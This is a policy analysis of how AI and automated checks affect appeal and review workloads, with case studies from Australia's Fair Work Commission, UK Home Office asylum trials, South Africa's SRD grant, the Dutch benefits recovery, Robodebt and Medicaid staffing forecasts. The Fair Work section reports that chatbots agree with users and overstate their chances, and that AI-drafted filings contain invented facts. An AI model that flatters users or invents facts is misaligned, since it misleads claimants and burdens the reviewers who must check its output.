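Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Before AI, 20 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 30 of the correctly refused. Reviewers handle 50 cases and, if they judge every case correctly, overturn 40% of them. Once AI makes appeals easy to draft, 60 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 240 of the correctly refused. Reviewers now handle 300 cases and overturn 20%. They need six times as many hours and correct three times as many errors, though managers might blame the lower overturn rate on frivolous appeals.

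### Claims at Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, attributes much of the recent growth in its caseload to AI. It hears disputes between workers and employers, not appeals against public agencies, but it too relies on a limited number of trained people. It received around 30,000 cases a year before 2023 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26, according to *Rise of AI slop Fair Work claims*, an article by Bartier Perry, a law firm that advises employers. By the end of April 2026 it had received 44,039, just 36 fewer than in the whole previous financial year, according to the Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026).

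The Commission's president, Hatcher (2026), inferred in *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note* that AI was the main cause of the growth in claims. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but they stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular. The Commission also found AI-generated language in many applications. New laws have given it more kinds of case since 2022, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher's view that the growth came from the traditional kinds, which are unfair dismissal claims and "general protections" claims. In a general protections claim, a worker alleges that the employer acted for a prohibited reason, such as discrimination.

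The Commission also estimated roughly, from official job statistics, that the share of dismissed workers who contested their dismissal rose from 75.6% in the year to February 2024 to 84.4% a year later, according to Dynamic Business. If the number of dismissals had stayed the same, that would have increased dismissal claims by about 12%. Hatcher expected the total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years, or about 19% a year, so the higher contest rate probably explains only part of the growth.

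About 40% of applicants surveyed by the Fair Work Commission had used AI to prepare or manage their case, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). The Commission's members, who hear the cases, put AI use at 50 to 75%, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*. Applicants may not admit to using AI, and members may mistake stiff human prose for AI writing.

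Many AI users would have claimed anyway. After 70% growth, the additional cases make up 41% of the workload. If 40% of applicants use AI, it could explain nearly all of the increase only if almost none of them would have claimed without it. At the members' higher estimates of AI use, the president's conclusion that AI is the main cause is more plausible.

The Commission's research suggests that AI adds cases in several ways. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that AI tools direct people who cannot claim unfair dismissal towards general protections claims, lower the "administrative, cognitive and emotional" barriers to claiming, guide applicants through the procedure and estimate their chances. These estimates are often too optimistic because chatbots tend to agree with users.

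The filings have also become harder to assess. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher has described claims with invented facts and appeal notices that list many grounds, all of which the Commission must address. He said hopeless cases had become harder to identify quickly. Bartier Perry's lawyers describe well-structured claims that are mostly padding. These are impressions from the tribunal's president and from lawyers who act for employers, not measurements of length or quality. If they are right, AI increases the time each case takes as well as the number of cases. For example, 70% more cases that each take 10% longer would mean 87% more work.

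The Commission also faces pressures other than AI. Because of a court ruling, it had to spend two and a half years deciding about 1,400 disputes over its own jurisdiction, and its budget is constrained.

### Valid claims that people once gave up on

Hatcher has also called it "a win in terms of access to justice" when AI tells dismissed workers about their options and the 21-day deadline. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes two decisions from August 2026 that show how differently AI-assisted claims can turn out.

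Baker, a casual academic at Macquarie University, used AI to help prepare his submissions. The Commission ruled that the university should treat him as a part-time employee. The legal test was fairly conventional, so AI seems mainly to have helped him see that he had a case and present it in a usable form.

A week later the Commission ordered Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi employee, to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's costs. Aldi had told him of his dismissal three days before he reached the six months' service generally needed to claim unfair dismissal, but his AI-drafted submissions relied on the wrong date. Commission staff pointed out the problem within two days of filing, and the member hearing the case wrote to him twice before the hearing, but he continued. Staff and a tribunal member spent time on a claim that could have been settled by comparing two dates.

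The older, more laborious process was also bad at separating strong cases from weak ones, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. AI could help some people with good cases who would otherwise give up, but it is less useful to people who never received the letter or have no internet access.

Nobody can tell how many of the Commission's new claims are valid without comparing their outcomes, which new rules may make easier. *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that since 20 October 2026, anyone using generative AI in a Commission case has had to disclose it and have a person verify every fact. The Commission could now compare the success rates of disclosed AI claims and other claims of the same type. The comparison will be imperfect if people hide their AI use for fear that it will count against them, although the Commission has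 said that compliant use will not affect its view of a case.

The rules also require lawyers and other professional representatives to link to every case they cite. People representing themselves are exempt because the Commission worried they would find this difficult. The exemption is fair, but staff must still look up citations from the people least able to recognise an invented one.

The Commission is also trying to settle weak cases sooner. In a pilot, staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and early results suggest many cases can finish quickly this way. That could take less staff time than a hearing, and it also gives applicants with good cases a chance to settle early.

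### Sorting the queue

Reviewers can use AI too. It can sort the queue, summarise files, draft decisions or decide cases.

Sorting is the least risky of these uses, as long as a person looks at every case. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool to help staff check workplace pay agreements before a member considers them. The tool extracts dates, compares clauses and flags possible problems for specialist staff. The Commission has also considered an AI voice agent to direct helpline callers. It has ruled out using generative AI to make decisions under the Fair Work Acts, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* (2026).

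A sorting error usually delays a person's case rather than making them lose it. In an overloaded office, though, reviewers may never reach a case at the back of the queue, so the delay can amount to a loss. An agency that sorts with AI therefore needs a maximum wait for every case, whatever its score.

### Summarising files: the Home Office trials

In 2024 the UK Home Office tried two AI tools with staff who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises the department's information about applicants' home countries. The table gives results from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

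| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Users who lacked full confidence in the tool's accuracy | 23% | 21% |

If such a tool saved 23 of the 80 minutes that each case takes in the office of twenty reviewers, the office could finish 168 cases a day instead of 120. That would cover a 40% rise in cases, but at 300 cases a day utilisation would still be 1.8.

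The time saved on summaries is also less certain than it looks. Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving does not include the specialists' time. Averaged over all summaries, including the rejected ones, the saving is about 21 minutes, so a check that took longer than that would cancel it. If the Home Office dropped the check and the error rate stayed the same, caseworkers would receive about 90 faulty summaries for every 1,000 cases. They would have trouble spotting the faults, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

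The Home Office found that decisions were of similar quality with and without the tools, but it checked only a sample. For the summaries, specialists had already removed the known errors from the cases, so the result shows little about how well caseworkers would cope with a bad summary. Caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often do not notice such an influence. Caseworkers also recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available. The summaries came from a 2024 model, so a newer model's error rate may be lower than 9%.

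The department stresses that caseworkers cannot decide a claim from a summary alone. If they still read the transcript closely, the time saved must come from finding passages faster or not rereading it. Otherwise, the summary has replaced part of the review. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, both tools create new text for the caseworker to consider instead of just indexing the sources.

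According to the minister, Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, all asylum caseworkers had access to the search tool by November 2025, and the department planned to roll out the summaries in the new year. Open Rights Group called for published findings, independent review and full guidance for caseworkers in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). Publishing the rate of faulty summaries in ordinary use would be a good start, since the trial could not measure their effect.

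### Drafting decisions

Writing reasons takes time that a better summary cannot save. In the Home Office trial, about 25 of the 37 minutes the search tool saved came at the decision-writing stage, which suggests that looking things up is a sizeable part of writing a decision.

Drafting tools could also affect which result a hurried reviewer chooses, since changing a decision usually takes more paperwork than upholding it. Software that drafted the reasons and recalculated the award could narrow that gap and remove a reason to leave mistakes in place. But if it drafted only letters upholding the decision, it would widen the gap. The reviewer should choose the result before asking for a draft.

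An AI draft can also hide a poor review. The blank decision letters in Medicare's AI programme at least alerted CMS that something was wrong. If a reviewer sent a fluent letter without reading the file, a tribunal would find that much harder to spot.

### Deciding: South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa has automated the first decision on applications for its Social Relief of Distress grant and, according to the government's critics, the appeal as well. The grant, introduced in May 2020 during the pandemic, now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults under 60 with incomes below R624 a month. About 15 million people are on the system and about 8.5 million receive the grant, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

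Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks them every month against government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also checks how much money entered their bank account that month. If the total exceeds R624, the system rejects them, whatever the money was for. Where the bank and database checks disagree, SASSA goes by the bank result. When SASSA first added a bank check, it declined about 1.9 million existing recipients in one month, and later agreed to reconsider using it.

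The system uses fixed rules and data matching, not a language model. It cannot tell a wage from a loan, or from money the account holder is keeping for someone else. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. People who failed the bank check described 230 deposits. About half were gifts or donations, often from within the household, 51 were money held for someone else, and only 31 were pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes took payment through the respondent's account.

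The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which sued the government over the grant, and they relied on self-reported income. They left out anyone who had received the grant in all three months. The survey therefore cannot give the programme's overall error rate, but it is good evidence of the kind of mistake the bank check makes.

A rejected applicant can appeal online within 90 days to a tribunal of independent members appointed by the minister. Under the regulations, applicants could not submit evidence that SASSA did not already have. Howson and colleagues say that an appeal only reran the same checks. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers told the court that applicants can correct the databases and that the tribunal then checks the updated information. Correcting a database may help someone it wrongly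 lists as employed, but it would not help the dressmaker's child, because the bank's record of the deposits is accurate.

Westerdale's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* reports that the government approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1%. An official attributed the rejections to better data checks, while the claimants' lawyer called a 99% refusal rate a "massive red flag". We can't tell from the refusal rate which of them is right, because repeating the same check on the same data gives the same answer whether or not that answer is correct.

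In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The judge found the bank check unfair and unreasonable because it ignored the purpose of deposits. He declared the rules authorising both kinds of check invalid, limited "income" to regular earnings from work, business or investments, and allowed appellants to submit new evidence. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices.

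Twala concluded that the government kept using the checks partly to cut costs by reducing the number of recipients. If so, extra reviewers would not have solved the problem unless the government had also let them approve more people.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. A lawyer for SASSA argued that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". The claimants' lawyer replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online, and that existing recipients would not have to reapply.

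The government has a point about appeals. The claimants' lawyer put the number at a million a month, or about 48,000 per working day. If each took 80 minutes, SASSA's tribunal would need about 8,000 full-time reviewers, and even at ten minutes each it would need about 1,000.

But the monthly checks create much of that work. A person who shares a bank account can fail the check every month and appeal every time. If a reviewer confirmed the arrangement once and SASSA recorded it, the person might not need to appeal again for the same reason. The court's narrower definition of income would prevent many of the rejections if SASSA had a way to apply it.

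### Consistent reviewers and repeated errors

The case for letting AI review decisions is strongest where a human reviewer would have only three minutes per file. A model does not tire, and an agency can give the last case of the day as much computing time as the first. Current models can also read a written explanation and compare it with a bank statement, which SASSA's checks did not do. If a model makes a systematic mistake, an audit may find the pattern, and the agency can then correct every affected case.

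Patent examiners' decisions worsened when they had less time, which supports the first half of that argument. The Home Office trials provide less evidence about the second half. They compared staff using AI with staff working without it at their normal pace, so they did not test whether a model decides better than a hurried person.

The main objection is that a second automated check may repeat the first one's mistake. In the extreme case of the overlap Ghanem describes, the same check runs again on the same data and catches none of the errors.

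Two different language models would not repeat each other so exactly, but if both relied on a summary that left out the applicant's explanation, neither could take it into account. South Africa's appeals are therefore strong evidence against repeating the same check on the same data, but weaker evidence against using a different model with fresh information. New data did change some results when SASSA updated its unemployment insurance records and approved people it had previously declined.

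An agency could compare a model with hurried staff by including the model in the trial of quick and full review described earlier. The model would decide the same 1,200 cases without seeing the staff's answers, and the agency would compare all the results with the careful second decisions. This would need no additional reviewers and would show how often the model and the staff made the same mistake, which matters if one is supposed to check the other.

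If the model did well, the agency could let it grant appeals and send the rest to a person, as CMS intends for Medicare approvals. At South Africa's volume of a million appeals a month, a model that granted 30% would still leave 700,000, which would need about 5,600 reviewers at 80 minutes per appeal.

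## Correcting mass errors afterwards

An agency that discovers thousands of wrong decisions again needs reviewers to work out which cases were wrong, what the right answers were, and often what the people affected lost. This usually takes longer than the original decision, which software may have made in seconds, because a reviewer may have to find ten-year-old records and hear the claimant's side. Corrections can therefore create their own backlog.

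Some agencies can avoid most case-by-case review through bulk correction, which cancels every decision that shares a fault. Australia did this for Robodebt, while the Netherlands asked parents affected by its childcare benefits scandal to apply and assessed them one at a time.

### The Netherlands: 69,600 applications

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped parents' childcare benefit or claimed it back, sometimes over a small irregularity, and treated many parents as fraudsters. The government began a recovery operation in 2020. About 69,600 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site.

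A new body, known by its Dutch initials, UHT, gave each applicant a quick first test and paid €30,000 to those who passed. It then made a full assessment, hearing the parent's story and calculating whether to pay more. By the end of 2025 UHT had finished nearly all the full assessments and recognised 43,753 parents, 63% of applicants, as victims, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's answers to questions from parliament. A third of these parents, 14,805, had failed the quick test. The test was a reasonable way to pay people early, but it missed so many victims that UHT was right not to treat a failure as final.

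UHT grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then shrank to 1,562 a year later, according to the answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Over those five years, its staff worked roughly 8,000 staff-years, or 25 working days per applicant. This overstates the time spent on assessments, because UHT's staff also dealt with objections, payments to children and requests for files. If assessments took only a fifth of that time, they would still average five working days per applicant, thirty times the 80 minutes in the earlier example of twenty reviewers.

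This is partly because of the files, some of which run to more than a thousand pages. In 2025 UHT took an average of 91 days to redact and send out a file, mainly because of a backlog of requests.

Nearly 14,000 parents asked for an internal review of their assessment, and 8,703 of these objections were still open at the end of 2025. The committee that advises UHT on these objections took 21 weeks on average, while the law gives UHT 12 weeks for the whole decision, or 18 with an extension. Asked why it did not enlarge the committee, the ministry said that capacity was not the only problem and that it would first try other measures, such as preventing new objections.

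Parents can also go to court when UHT misses a deadline. Judges set UHT a new deadline 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of them, or 79%. The junior minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a letter that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had concluded in June 2026 that penalty payments for lateness no longer worked as an incentive (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). A court order may move one parent up the queue, but others then wait longer because the order does not add reviewers.

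### The second Dutch queue

Some parents lost far more than €30,000, for example because they had to sell their home or close a business. They can claim for this further damage once they have had the full assessment. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and Palmen expects about 26,000 claims in all. A committee used to calculate each claim individually. Palmen wrote that clearing the queue that way would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years.

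The government therefore steered parents towards two routes that use standard amounts for each kind of loss. A foundation called SGH listens to the parent's story and works out the damage. On an online portal, MijnHerstel, parents report their losses themselves. Parents can get an offer through the portal within a month, while the foundation takes about three months, but four in five choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Many of them presumably want someone to listen to what happened to them.

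In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month. It needs to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every parent an offer by the end of 2027. That rate implies about 10,000 remaining claims, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. Parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation started on their claims, according to a newspaper report cited in the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026). The government once planned for the foundation to reach 14,000 settlements a year but has dropped that figure as unrealistic.

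UHT cut a third of its staff in the year its assessments ended, while the foundation still needed to build up to around 120 damage analysts. UHT's spare staff could help only if they could do the analysts' work.

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in all. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent went to parents as compensation from the first test and the full assessment. The rest includes payments to children, help with debts, compensation for further damage, and administration. About a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards is for administration.

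More claims may follow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), another set of parliamentary questions. UHT has recognised 122,715 children, who receive an average of about €7,000. If many of them claimed more, the end date would be delayed again. The government had also promised to re-examine the cases of all affected families whose children the authorities had taken into care, but this is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

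### Australia: refunds to 381,000 people

Once the Australian government accepted that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, every debt that the Robodebt scheme had based on averaging was invalid, whatever the person had earned. The government began paying refunds in July 2020, eight months after it stopped averaging, without checking whether each person owed money.

By June 2021 the Australian government had committed to withdrawing about A$1.763 billion in robodebt debts and refunding A$751 million of that to 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The table also shows the two court settlements and the breakdown from nestegg's *Court approves robodebt class action settlement*.

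| Cost to the government | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money people had repaid | 751 |
| Remaining balances cancelled on partly repaid debts | 744 |
| Debts cancelled where nobody had repaid anything | 268 |
| First settlement, 2021 | 112 |
| Second settlement, 2026 | 548.5 |
| Total | 2,423.5 |

Some reports count the refunds on top of the A$1.763 billion, but the first three rows add up to that figure. The government identified these debts, or at least agreed to cancel them, in stages. In November 2020 it planned to cancel A$398 million, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*, and by June 2021 the figure was just over A$1 billion.

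Australia corrected the debts of about 430,000 people in roughly a year, while UHT needed five years for 69,600 applicants. The comparison overstates Australia's success, because refunds returned people's money but did not compensate them for harms such as lost jobs or months of distress. That compensation took much longer.

A 2021 class action settlement provided A$112 million, including A$8.4 million in legal costs, for about 380,000 people, or around A$270 each after those costs. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) point out in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* that almost a third of the 648,000 class members got nothing. About as many members had no debt based on income averaging for the government to refund or cancel, so most of those who got nothing had probably been billed on other evidence or not billed at all.

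The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what ministers and officials had known. The lead claimants appealed because they no longer thought the settlement fair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), and the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million. In June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) set aside the first settlement and approved the new one.

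About 125,000 people who registered will share A$475 million of this, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They will receive an average of A$3,800 each and make up less than a fifth of the original class. Some of the others may not have been eligible, but people who missed the notice or wanted nothing more to do with Centrelink will also get nothing. The payments are due by the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended.

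### Which errors an agency can correct in bulk

Bulk correction works when a single fault is enough to invalidate a decision and the agency's records show which decisions it affected. Robodebt's income averaging met both conditions, as did a missing exemption in New Zealand's benefit law that stopped pensioners' winter payments.

The Dutch errors had no such common feature, and two parents with the same letter on file could have very different cases. To decide whether officials had been biased against a parent, UHT considered five criteria, such as whether they had stopped the benefit without looking at her case, demanded too many documents or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. A single criterion could be enough, or several together. The surviving records did not fully show what had happened, so UHT relied heavily on the parent's own account.

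An agency can test whether it can correct the errors in bulk by trying to write a database query that finds the wrong decisions. If the query also returns many correct ones, the agency has to decide how many of those it is willing to cancel.

Some programmes contain both errors that can be corrected all at once and errors that need individual review. In Michigan, MiDAS had not established intent in any of the fraud findings it made alone, so the state could have cancelled all those penalties together, although this would have let some real fraudsters off. Reviewers would then have had to decide only whether the agency had overpaid each person, which differs from case to case.

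### Paying people who did owe money

The main objection to bulk correction is that it rewards some people who were in the wrong. In the earlier example, the person who hid a year's earnings owed more than the amount calculated by averaging, but a bulk refund would return everything she had repaid.

The average Robodebt refund was about A$1,970. If reviewing a case took 80 minutes and cost A$150, individual review would pay for itself if it showed that at least 8% of the money was really owed to the government, so refunding everyone without review looks careless on those figures.

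An 80-minute review is realistic only if the evidence exists, and recipients would have had to produce payslips up to ten years old. At 25 working days per case, as in the Dutch operation, a review would have cost more than ten times the refund. The government had also taken the money without lawful proof, so keeping it during a review would have prolonged the wrong.

Individual assessment may not prevent such payments either. In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, which would be nearly half of those UHT recognised. The disputed payments went to parents whom UHT accepted as victims because the tax authority could not show that it had written to them before cutting their benefit to zero.

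Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that dispatch records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. UHT would have to repeat every full assessment to find out how many of these parents had been wronged. She refuses to do this because it would be hard to carry out and cause great unrest. The government had also promised parents that they could keep what they received. Her refusal is reasonable, but it means that the number of undeserved payments is still unknown after five years of individual assessment.

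### What individual correction costs the people who wait

Debts and legal action continue while people wait for a correction. In the Netherlands, 242 parents used an emergency procedure to prevent an eviction or a seizure of their property. Individual correction also reaches only those who apply, so it may miss many of the people whom appeals miss. A bulk refund does not require people to prove anything.

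An agency can combine bulk correction with individual review by cancelling debts and paying everyone a flat sum, then keeping its reviewers for people with larger losses. The Dutch €30,000 payment partly did this. About 60% of recognised parents ended up with exactly that amount, so the full assessment added nothing to the payment for those of them who had already passed the quick test. Yet only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and declined the assessment. Declining meant they could not claim for further damage, so even parents who were content with the flat sum had a reason to insist on being assessed. If they had been free to come back later, more of them might have declined, and UHT could have reached the others sooner.

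## Forecasting review work before a system is scaled up

Before launching a new system, an agency can use rates from a pilot or a similar scheme to estimate how much review work it will create. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to find rates that will still hold when the caseload is hundreds of times larger.

### The calculation in six steps

1. Estimate the number of cases for each week or month as well as for the year. The agency can often do this without contacting anyone, by running the new rule on last year's records. In comments on the US Medicaid work requirements, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) noted that applying automated rules to historical data would improve forecasts.
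2. Multiply the cases by the share of people who will make contact, the share who will ask for an internal review and the share who will appeal. Each of these is a separate stream of work.
3. Multiply each stream by the average number of contacts per person and by the handling time.
4. Divide by the hours that a full-time worker spends on cases in a year. Someone who works 225 days of 7.5 hours, and spends a sixth of that time on breaks, training and meetings, has about 1,400 hours left.
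5. Divide by a target utilisation such as 0.85, because waits lengthen sharply close to full capacity.
6. Repeat the calculation for every body that receives cases later, with its own rates, handling times and staff.

For one stream of work, steps 2 to 5 come to

staff = (V × s × k × L) / (H × ρ),

where V is the number of cases in a year, s the share of people in that stream, k the number of contacts each of them makes, L the handling time in hours, H the productive hours of one worker and ρ the target utilisation.

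### Robodebt's 783,000 checks

DHS planned about 783,000 checks for 2016–17, and its 2015 pilot had already produced the rates needed to forecast the review work. The table applies those rates to the planned checks. The result is hypothetical because DHS paused the scheme long before it reached that number. The handling times and the 1,400 hours are assumptions.

| Work | Share of cases | Number | Time each | Full-time staff |
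|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts after the first letter | 40% | 313,200 | 30 minutes | 112 |
| Contacts about the outcome | 10% | 78,300 | 30 minutes | 28 |
| Internal reviews | 2% | 15,660 | 80 minutes | 15 |

Handling contacts alone would take about 140 full-time staff. Adding internal reviews raises the total to 155, and a target utilisation of 85% raises it to 182. That is still too few for the busy months. At 20,000 letters a week, the year's work would have arrived in 39 weeks, and keeping pace would have taken about 240 people.

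Formal reviews also made up only some of the disputes. According to Glenn, people could send in new information at any time, and DHS set no limit on how often it would reassess a debt. If everyone who contacted DHS about the outcome had required an 80-minute reassessment, it would have needed another 75 staff, five times the number needed for the formal reviews.

The staffing estimate depends most on the figure of 30 minutes per contact. Mr J, the man with the mistaken debt of $92.28, spent 97 minutes on the phone. If every contact in the table had taken that long, DHS would have needed about 450 staff for contacts alone. This is probably too high, since he spent some of that time on hold, when no staff member was helping him. His 97 minutes covered three calls, an average of 32 minutes each, so nearly all of the difference between 140 and 450 staff comes from repeat contacts. Settling people's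 questions in the first call would have saved about 300 posts.

The last step is to estimate how many cases will go on to the next body. If a tenth of the people who asked for an internal review had gone on to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, it would have received 1,566 more cases. The tribunal could not have foreseen them from its own records, so DHS would have had to warn it.

DHS listed insufficient resources as a danger in its August 2015 risk plan. Glenn found, however, that the plan's list of possible causes left out the one that mattered, that people might struggle with the website and need more help than DHS expected.

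### Why pilot rates mislead

A pilot often starts with the cases most likely to be wrong. In the Robodebt pilot, 69.6% of all checks ended in a debt, compared with 76.8% in the risk categories DHS had targeted. As an agency works down its list, it reaches more people who owe nothing and have good reason to object, so the contest rate from the early cases will probably underestimate the rate at full scale.

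Pilots tend to have better staff than the full scheme. HMRC's Child Benefit checks found a much smaller share of ineligible claims after temporary workers replaced the pilot's experienced staff and the procedure changed. Staff did the calculations in the Robodebt pilot, so the pilot could not show how many people would need help doing them online.

Some pilots rely on volunteers, who are likely to put up with a confusing form for longer than people who had no choice. The Robodebt pilot avoided this problem by drawing random samples. But a few thousand letters attract no press coverage, and at full scale, newspaper stories prompted calls from people whose debts were unrelated to the website. A small pilot also creates no queue, so it produces no calls about delays.

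Counting appeals too soon understates the appeal rate, and this bias is the hardest to notice. Suppose a four-month pilot issues the same number of decisions each month. Of the people who will eventually appeal, 10% do so in the month of the decision, 40% by the end of the next month, 70% by the end of the third and 90% by the end of the fourth. When the pilot ends, the agency will have received only 52.5% of the appeals its decisions will eventually produce. A measured rate of 2% then implies an eventual rate of 2%/0.525, or 3.8%. For 783,000 cases, that is nearly 30,000 reviews instead of 15,660. Insurers make the same kind of correction for accidents that customers have yet to report.

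DHS wrote up its pilot only about four months after starting it, so its 2% figure probably needed correcting for challenges that came in later. To make that correction, an agency has to record the date of each decision and each challenge, and keep counting challenges after the pilot ends.

### From a single figure to a range

Chance accounts for little of the uncertainty. If the 40% contact rate covers all 2,600 people in the pilot, the true rate for similar people is probably between 38% and 42%, which gives 298,000 to 328,000 contacts at full scale. Internal reviews are less certain because there were only 45 of them. The 95% range is about 33 to 60, which gives 10,000 to 18,000 reviews at full scale.

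The larger risk is that the full scheme will differ from the pilot. In New Zealand's benefit reviews, one wrong percentage in the forecast multiplied the work for staff at the Ministry of Social Development by 2.4. An agency can allow for errors of this size by using a low and a high value for each input to its forecast.

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the forecast's range if the errors are unrelated, because some will cancel out. If three unrelated inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, the worst case is a factor of eight, but a reasonable range is a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3). In review work, though, the errors are often related. A confusing letter makes more people ring, makes them ring more often and makes each call longer. Describing a few consistent scenarios is safer, as in this table for Robodebt contacts.

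| Scenario | Enquirers per 100 cases | Minutes per enquirer | Full-time staff | Staff at 85% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letters, simple questions | 30 | 20 | 56 | 66 |
| Pilot rates | 50 | 30 | 140 | 165 |
| Pilot rates, with repeat calls | 50 | 97 | 452 | 532 |
| Confusing letters and press coverage | 80 | 97 | 723 | 851 |

The top estimate is 13 times the bottom one, which is too wide a range to plan hiring, but it shows which inputs the agency should measure first. A trial release of 1,000 cases would bring in about 500 enquirers at the pilot rates. Logging the time staff spend on each enquirer would give the average to within about 10%, even if the times vary widely. DHS had such a release in July 2016, but its letters gave no phone number, so many of the calls would have gone to general lines, where staff could not easily trace them to the trial.

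### Review costs in the savings estimate

Governments usually approve an automated check because they expect it to save money. If the estimate counts the money recovered but not the cost of review, the scheme looks better the fewer reviewers it has, and the phone lines are left without a budget of their own.

In Robodebt, the cost of answering people would not have changed the decision to scale it up. If a worker costs A$100,000 a year, 140 staff cost A$14 million a year and 450 cost A$45 million, while the government expected A$1.7 billion from the whole package over five years. Review could have reduced the savings by more than the staff cost. At the pilot's rates, 783,000 checks would have produced debts worth about A$1.39 billion. If review had removed a tenth of that, the loss would have been A$139 million, about three times the annual cost of the larger phone team. A savings estimate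 should therefore subtract both the cost of reviewers and the value of the debts they will remove.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agencies document the basis for the assumptions in such budget measures, including their data sources, and give this material to the finance department so that it could test the figures. The recommendations do not mention review costs, but they cover assumptions such as contact rates and handling times. A finance official who asked for the source of the contact rate would have found the pilot, and could have asked what DHS planned to do about the 60% of people who had not replied.

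### Medicaid: 20 million people to check

US states now have to make this kind of forecast for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which is run by the states and partly funded by the federal government. A law of July 2025 requires most states to check that certain adults spend at least 80 hours a month on work, study, volunteering or similar activities. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets the general deadline at 1 January 2027. The rule covers about 20 million adults aged 19 to 64, most of whom gained cover when states expanded Medicaid.

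States must check whether each person complies or is exempt on application and at every renewal, and the law increases renewals for this group from one a year to two. *Implementing Costly Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, 2026) lists seven ways a non-exempt person can comply, including earning at least $580 a month, and nine categories of exemption. If a state cannot verify that someone complies or is exempt, it must send a notice and allow at least 30 days for a reply.

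The amount of review work depends mainly on how many cases the state can settle from existing records such as payroll data. For example, suppose a state checks 20 million people twice a year, which makes 40 million checks. If records settle 80% of them, staff must handle the other 8 million, which at 30 minutes each would take about 2,900 full-time workers. If records settle 60%, the state would need about 5,700. A state should therefore measure the share of checks that its records can settle before it decides how many people to hire.

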